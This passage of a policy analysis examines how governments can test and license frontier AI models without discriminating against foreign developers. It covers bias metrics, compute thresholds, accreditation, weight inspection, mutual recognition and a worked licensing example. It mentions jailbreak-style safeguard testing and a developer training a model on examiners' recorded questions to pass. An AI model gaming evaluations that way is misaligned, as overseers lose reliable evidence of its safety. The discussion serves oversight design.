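In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model that was foreign to both governments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest models. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

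Britain has less reason than the United States to favour American developers, so its participation makes the result more credible. But Britain is a close American ally, and the two institutes ran the tests together. China's public register lists no scores or refusals, so there is no Chinese equivalent of the CAISI reports to compare them with.

### What would reveal a biased AI examiner

Patent examination is the closer precedent for an AI licence, because in both cases officials judge a technical product that a foreign company wants to sell or protect, and many governments call AI strategic. The motives differ, though, because refusing a foreign patent lets local firms use the invention free, while refusing a foreign model may help a local developer but denies the model to every local business that wanted to use it.

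The FDA study suggests that bias is most likely where an official judges by eye. Most AI tests leave a record that lets someone else repeat them, so there should be less room for bias in the scores than in decisions about paperwork, waiting times and how hard to test a model. Officials can also act against foreign firms on less evidence, as the FDA does with imports.

Patent researchers' use of twins would work for AI too, if several governments tested the same models. For each model, take one examiner's score minus the average score from the others. Then calculate

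B = average gap for foreign models − average gap for domestic models.

Suppose the score is the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. An examiner who scores domestic models 2 percentage points lower than other examiners do, and foreign models 12 points lower, has a B of −10. An examiner who is equally strict with both groups has a B of zero. The method can't show which examiner is at fault, and it misses any bias that all the examiners share. American and British examiners might both distrust Chinese models, for example, so the comparison should include an examiner from a country outside their alliance.

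Approval rates alone will reveal very little because there are so few frontier models. Suppose an authority refuses 26% of domestic applications and 33% of equally good foreign ones. That seven-point gap is at the top of the overall range of four to seven points for China's strategic patents. Researchers would need about 670 applications from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, but Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains only 33 frontier models. With 15 models on each side, only a gap of about 45 points would show up reliably. Test scores are more informative than a yes or no, but asking the same model thousands of questions doesn't add developers to the sample.

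Records of the examiner's effort would therefore be more useful. Suppose each attempt to break a model's safeguards has a 1% chance of success. An examiner who tries 50 times has a 39% chance of breaking them, and one who tries 200 times has an 87% chance. If the examiner made 50 attempts on each domestic model and 200 on each foreign one, the foreign models would look far less safe even if all the models were identical. In its hijacking tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI reported the success rate after each attempt for every model, which makes such bias easy to spot. The choice of settings can also bias results. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, recommended for mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

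Bias can also appear in waiting times. Studies of Chinese patents from before and after China joined the WTO found that local applicants got their patents faster, which grant rates alone would not show. A licensing authority's records should also cover developers who withdrew or never applied, since some may have expected a refusal.

Incident rates after approval can also help show whether examiners favour home firms. If an authority demands more of foreign developers, the foreign models it approves should cause fewer incidents per user than the domestic ones. Serious incidents are rare, so a difference could take years to detect.

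Some evidence could come sooner. UK AISI and CAISI published one set of results for Kimi K3 and the American models. If the two bodies tested the next Chinese model separately, with the same American models for comparison, and each published its own scores, researchers could calculate B.

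## How to design evaluation and licensing rules that do not discriminate

Officials can prevent most of the harm to foreign developers when they draft a rule, usually without lowering safety. Each kind of harm has a fairly specific remedy, though a few require help from other governments.

| How a rule can hurt foreign developers | Remedy at home | Help from other countries |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold that spares local firms | A trigger tied to danger, with published reasons | None needed |
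| Tests that suit local products | Notice and comment before adoption | Shared test methods |
| Slow or arbitrary decisions | Published criteria, deadlines, written reasons, appeal | None needed |
| Repeated testing | Accredited evaluators of any nationality | Acceptance of foreign results or licences |
| A compulsory local office | An authorised representative | None needed |
| Leaks of model weights | Inspection on the developer's computers | Inspection by the home regulator |
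| Fines on worldwide turnover | Protection for firms that follow official advice | None needed |
| A rule that outlives its reasons | A review date | Up-to-date international standards |

### Choosing what triggers the rule

Computing power is a convenient trigger for these rules because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. But it is only a guide to danger, and it becomes a worse one as training gets more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would be just as dangerous but fall far below a 10²⁶ threshold. Testing what a model can do comes closer to the government's concern, but somebody has to pay for the tests.

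A government can give every model above a computing threshold a cheap screening test for dangerous abilities, then fully evaluate only the models that score above a set mark. Suppose screening costs $200,000 per model and a full evaluation costs $20 million. If ten models cross the threshold and four score above the mark, developers pay $82 million in total, compared with $200 million if all ten were fully evaluated. A government that fully evaluated all ten would have trouble passing the necessity test unless it could show that screening missed dangerous models.

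For models that score below the threshold, a developer's own declaration may be enough. Speakers at a WTO meeting in March 2026 recommended such declarations for lower-risk products and said they work best where authorities check products on the market and the law makes companies liable for harm (Business and Maritime West Africa, *WTO TBT Members Mark Two Years of Verification Guidelines, Discuss Trade Concerns*, 2026).

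A computing threshold can also miss a dangerous model just below it, and that model may be domestic. The authority therefore needs the power to require evaluation of smaller models for a stated reason, such as a public test score above the screening mark. It should also publish the scores of the nearest models on each side of the threshold, including the largest domestic model, so that foreign developers can check where the authority set it.

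### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

Published criteria help foreign developers most, but Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, warn against writing detailed criteria too early. Detailed rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, and nobody yet understands the risks well. They recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier models safe and secure, monitor how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is truer of domestic developers in close contact with the regulator than of foreign developers who have to guess what it expects.

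A government can follow this advice and still limit the disadvantage by publishing every decision with its reasons, so that later applicants see how the authority interprets the principle. It can also post its answers to one developer's questions for all developers to see. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) similarly suggest that certificates give most weight to governance criteria that last, such as ethics training for AI developers, and that certifiers revise the technical criteria as the technology changes.

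Deadlines also need care. If a model's potential sales halve every four months, as in the earlier example, a 15-day review costs the developer about 8% of its revenue and a 60-day review about 29%. An authority can get around any deadline by asking for one more document, so the rule should let it pause the review period only once.

If the authority misses its deadline, automatic approval would protect foreign developers best, but it would put an untested model on the market because the authority was short of staff. A compromise is to let the developer sell to a limited number of business customers until the authority decides.

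A developer that is refused approval needs written reasons, so it can find out whether the authority held others to the same standard, and it needs somewhere to complain. The TBT Agreement requires a procedure for reviewing complaints about product testing, and GATS requires members to provide a way to review official decisions that affect trade in services. Courts are usually too slow for a product that becomes outdated within months. When the dispute is about a test score, a second accredited laboratory could repeat the test within two weeks, leaving courts to handle disputes about the law.

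### Evaluators, representatives and access to weights

In accreditation, an independent body confirms that a laboratory is competent and impartial. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's accreditation body, explains that international standards already cover most of this work. The ISO/IEC 17000 series includes standards for testing laboratories (17025), inspection bodies (17020) and bodies that certify products (17065). A laboratory in Nairobi can meet these standards as well as one in Berlin, so an authority that needs competent evaluators has no reason to ask where they come from.

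The standards for AI tests themselves are much less complete. When Kuch and Kirmes wrote in 2024, there was no agreed way to measure a model's robustness, for example, and no agreed score at which a model counts as robust. Two accredited laboratories could therefore test the same model competently and disagree. Kuch and Kirmes give an important role to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages its AI, because auditors can check a company's procedures even when they can't predict what its model will do. For a frontier licence, checking procedures is a poor substitute for testing the model, because a company can follow good procedures and still have a model that explains how to grow anthrax.

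The authority that runs the tests should not also promote the domestic industry. NIST, which houses the American testing centre, reorganised a consortium in 2026 whose tasks include both drafting standards for testing AI and fostering the use of American-made AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. This doesn't show that NIST's tests are biased, but a foreign applicant would reasonably prefer that separate agencies handle testing and promotion.

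An authorised representative costs less than a local office and still gives officials someone to enforce an order against. One law firm can represent many developers. If a representative costs $300,000 a year and serves 30 small developers, each pays $10,000.

Examiners can inspect weights without taking a copy:

1. Before the test, the developer calculates a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single number, and sends it to the authority.
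2. Examiners run their tests on the developer's computers, in person or over a monitored connection. They take away the results and leave the weights behind.
3. After release, an inspector recalculates the fingerprint on the servers that customers use. If it has changed, the developer is selling a different model from the one the examiners tested.

None of this requires the source code that some trade agreements protect. However, a developer could record the examiners' questions and train the model to pass. This is a reason to switch off logging, which the European Commission can demand, but without logs the developer has to trust that the examiners copy nothing. A sealed computer that neither side can open alone would protect both the questions and the model, but it would be expensive and complicated to set up.

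Examiners learn trade secrets on the job. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest borrowing the methods the International Atomic Energy Agency used to protect secret intelligence about nuclear sites. The agency had staff sign confidentiality agreements, showed the material to only a few of them and punished leaks.

A government that wants to keep fines on worldwide turnover can promise never to impose one on a developer for following its written advice.

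### Notice before, review after

GATS doesn't oblige governments to give advance notice of a draft rule on chatbots, but they can choose to. Companies can use the WTO's ePing platform to find the notices that governments file under the TBT Agreement. Members filed a record 5,206 of these in 2025, about 14 a day, so a small developer would need to filter them by subject. Foreign comments are most useful for identifying burdens that the drafters missed.

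The TBT Agreement also forbids governments from keeping a technical regulation when the reasons for it no longer exist or a less trade-restrictive rule would be enough. Scheduled reviews, say every two years, make the authority check this without waiting for a complaint. Each review should include the same notice and published comparison as the original rule. Otherwise, a government could use it to move the threshold just above its own developer's next model.

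### Three depths of cooperation

Even if a country does all of this, it may still repeat tests that nine other countries have already run on the same model. Governments can reduce this duplication by sharing test methods, accepting each other's test results, or accepting each other's licences. An invented example helps compare the savings from each option. A full evaluation costs $20 million, of which *p* = $8 million is for preparing the tests, *r* = $8 million is for running them and *a* = $4 million is for the application. The number of countries is *n*.

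| Arrangement | What each further country still does | Total cost | With ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | Everything | n(p + r + a) | $200 million |
| Shared test methods | Runs the tests and decides | p + n(r + a) | $128 million |
| Accepted test results | Decides | p + r + na | $56 million |
| Accepted licences | Nothing, unless something goes wrong | p + r + a | $20 million |

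The savings increase with the depth of cooperation, and so does the damage that one careless authority can do.

Governments have so far got no further than shared methods for frontier models. Their main forum is a network of government testing bodies founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science" and made the UK its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

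The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that it began with a pilot exercise in which members tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The network then tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. A later exercise covered AI agents. The Australian department and AISI don't list the United States among the participants in the last two exercises.

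In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test and should check whether safeguards work in several languages (AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). Later that year they met in Seoul and completed their first guide for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and test a model's full ability (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

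This is useful groundwork for accepting foreign results, but it does not commit any member to accepting them. National aims also differ. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the American centre's participation as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese developer would be unlikely to regard the resulting methods as neutral, even if every test were sound.

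### Accepting foreign results

Governments have long accepted foreign test results for ordinary goods. The WTO's handbook *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014) lists approaches ranging from one country's decision to trust foreign results to formal agreements between governments. In March 2024 the TBT Committee added non-binding guidelines to help regulators choose and design testing procedures (ANAB's *WTO TBT Committee Adopts New Guidelines to Support Conformity Assessment* (2024)). According to ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, they recommend accreditation as a source of confidence in laboratories and note that two worldwide arrangements among accreditation bodies, one of them run by ILAC, can help governments accept each other's results.

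Worldwide arrangements save a lot of negotiation, because ten countries that each signed a separate agreement with every other would need 45 agreements. Trager and colleagues describe how the International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs certification schemes for electrical goods, has its assessment bodies review one another and forbids participating countries from repeating a test.

Countries' capacity to test AI models is too unequal for such a ban at present. Britain's institute has about 100 staff and £360 million (about $480 million) of government money, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. India had no body dedicated to testing models for its market as of autumn 2026, according to a column in Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI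 Safety Institute*.

Even a well-funded examiner can't evaluate a model without access to it. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1 (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). The administration reversed the policy in October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked whether the change would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Any country relying on British reports about American models would also have had no reports on the withheld ones.

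### Accepting foreign licences

Aviation shows how countries can accept whole foreign licences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum requirements for the national authorities that license pilots. Chinese law recognises a foreign crew licence if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. A country can also stop flights when something goes wrong, as Britain did in 2015 with flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed.

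Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for frontier AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify the countries that enforced them, rather than certifying companies. A certified country might have to license large models (for example, those trained with more than 10²⁴ operations), the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would carry out the inspections, so a developer's secrets would mostly stay with its own government.

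Certified countries would pressure uncertified ones by refusing to import their goods made with the help of AI, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. If certification depended on enforcing these bans, enforcement would be the default, and a government would need political effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that one large market's departure could set off a series of others.

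They cite aviation as evidence that the approach works. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when countries founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft probably account for much of the drop. Their comparison with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is weaker. The share of countries that comply with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but they concede that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure.

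The proposal would also make nationality a test again. A careful developer in an uncertified country would lose its foreign markets because of its government's failings. The organisation could monitor firms directly for governments that lack the staff, which would help a developer in a poor country but not one whose government refused to take part. Letting any developer apply for itself would fix this but would weaken the pressure on governments.

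Trager and colleagues think such bans are compatible with trade law on the face of it, because of the exceptions for health and security and the TBT Agreement's favourable treatment of rules based on international standards. The argument is reasonable for a dangerous model but much weaker for a shoe whose maker used an uncertified model to plan deliveries. Refusing the shoe puts pressure on a government without protecting anyone who would have worn it, and customs officers couldn't tell which shoes to refuse.

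No such organisation existed by December 2026. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and plans to pursue it through the UK's G20 presidency, but President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

### Secret tests and weak examiners

An authority can publish its criteria while keeping its test questions secret. It can't publish questions about biological weapons, because they might help an attacker and because developers might train their models on the answers. Canada's safety institute proposes being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but keeping dangerous data and the tricks that defeat safeguards secret. Under this approach, an authority can publish the subject, the scoring method, the pass mark, the number of attempts and some harmless sample questions, and release old questions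 once they are no longer dangerous.

A laboratory in another country could hold a sealed copy of the test and repeat it on request when an applicant fails on questions it can't see. This works well when the dispute is about a score, but poorly when the authority refuses a model because of a single clever attack, since the second laboratory may fail to reproduce it.

Accepting foreign results also exposes a country to the mistakes of weak regulators abroad. Accrediting individual laboratories instead of trusting countries removes part of the problem. Random audits would not reliably catch the remaining mistakes because there are too few frontier models. If an authority fully retests one report in five, a laboratory that has wrongly passed three models still has a 51% chance (0.8³) of going undetected.

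Repeating a small share of the tests in every report works better. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and the true figure is 80%. If the authority repeats 200 of the questions, it should expect about 160 refusals instead of 190, a gap five times as large as chance would usually produce. But the repeat has to be thorough enough to find weaknesses. British testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in the spring of 2026. A laboratory that stopped after one hour would have passed the chatbot, and a quick repeat of its questions would have found nothing wrong.

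### Closed clubs and easy examiners

Countries tend to cooperate with their allies first. Trager and colleagues say a small club can start quickly and share secrets more freely, but they think it would lose legitimacy and compliance among the countries left out. GATS gives outsiders some protection, because a government that accepts one country's licences must give other WTO members an adequate chance to negotiate a similar arrangement or show that their own licences deserve the same treatment. So a club should publish its entry requirements and admit any country or laboratory that meets them.

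This reply is the weakest because a chance to negotiate is not a right to join, and Washington is unlikely to accept a Chinese laboratory's reports, however good its methods. Poorer countries face a different obstacle, the cost of setting up an examining body. Existing members can help them overcome it. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan's aviation safety in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

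Until standards converge, a government can also accept a foreign rule that differs from its own if it decides that the rule achieves the same aim. In 2000 the WTO's TBT Committee noted that some regulators had already done this as an interim measure. For AI, this would mean that a developer did not have to rewrite its safety plan for each country, even where governments distrusted each other's laboratories.

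Companies may look for the most lenient evaluator. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists preventing this as one purpose of making rules consistent across countries. Accepting foreign results before the rules are consistent would encourage it. Suppose a dangerous model has an independent 10% chance of passing at each laboratory. A developer that quietly tries five laboratories has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass, and can show the authority only that result.

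Licensing rules can address laboratory shopping, in which a developer tries several laboratories until one passes its model, by requiring developers to register each test before it starts and disclose every result. Many countries require this for trials of new medicines. If a model failed at four laboratories before passing at a fifth, the failures would be on record and would count against the pass. Without a register, an assurance that all accredited laboratories are equally strict is not very convincing, because there are few agreed tests.

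### One applicant from start to finish

Suppose Quilla, a Chilean company, wants to sell an online chatbot in a country with one frontier developer of its own, Halden. The government publishes a draft rule requiring every developer to test its model in a data centre inside the country. Quilla objects that Halden already has such a data centre, and that examiners could learn as much by remote inspection. The final rule allows either method.

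Quilla's model took 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is above the threshold of 10²⁶. It scores 48 on the screening test, above the threshold of 40, so it needs a licence. Halden's model took only 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, but it scores 45 on public tests, and the authority has called it in for review as well.

No laboratory in Chile has the right accreditation, so Quilla hires one in Singapore, registers the test and sends the authority a fingerprint of the weights. The laboratory finds that the model refuses 94% of dangerous requests in English and Spanish, above the 90% pass mark. Quilla files the report through a local law firm that represents a dozen other foreign developers.

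The authority has 15 days. It repeats 200 of the laboratory's questions on Quilla's servers, gets 187 refusals and accepts the report. It then tests the model in the national language, which the laboratory in Singapore hadn't covered, and the model refuses only 78% of dangerous requests. On day 12 the authority rejects the application in a letter that gives the score, the pass mark, the number of attempts and Halden's result on the same test, 92%.

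Quilla can't see the questions, suspects they were unfair, and asks for a review. A Canadian laboratory that holds a sealed copy of the test repeats it and gets 79%, so Quilla drops the complaint, improves the safeguards and applies again on day 40. The authority repeats the national-language test, quickly checks that the English results haven't changed, and grants the licence on day 46.

Under the same assumption about falling sales, the wait has cost Quilla about 23% of its potential revenue. Halden, which was approved on day 15, lost about 8%. Most of the difference comes from a real fault in Quilla's safeguards, and some comes from Halden's years of work in the national language, an advantage the licensing rules did not create.

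Quilla next applies in a neighbouring country that speaks Spanish and accepts the Singapore report, so it pays $4 million there instead of $20 million. Five weeks later it updates the model to write better code. Both authorities repeat the hacking tests but not the biology tests.
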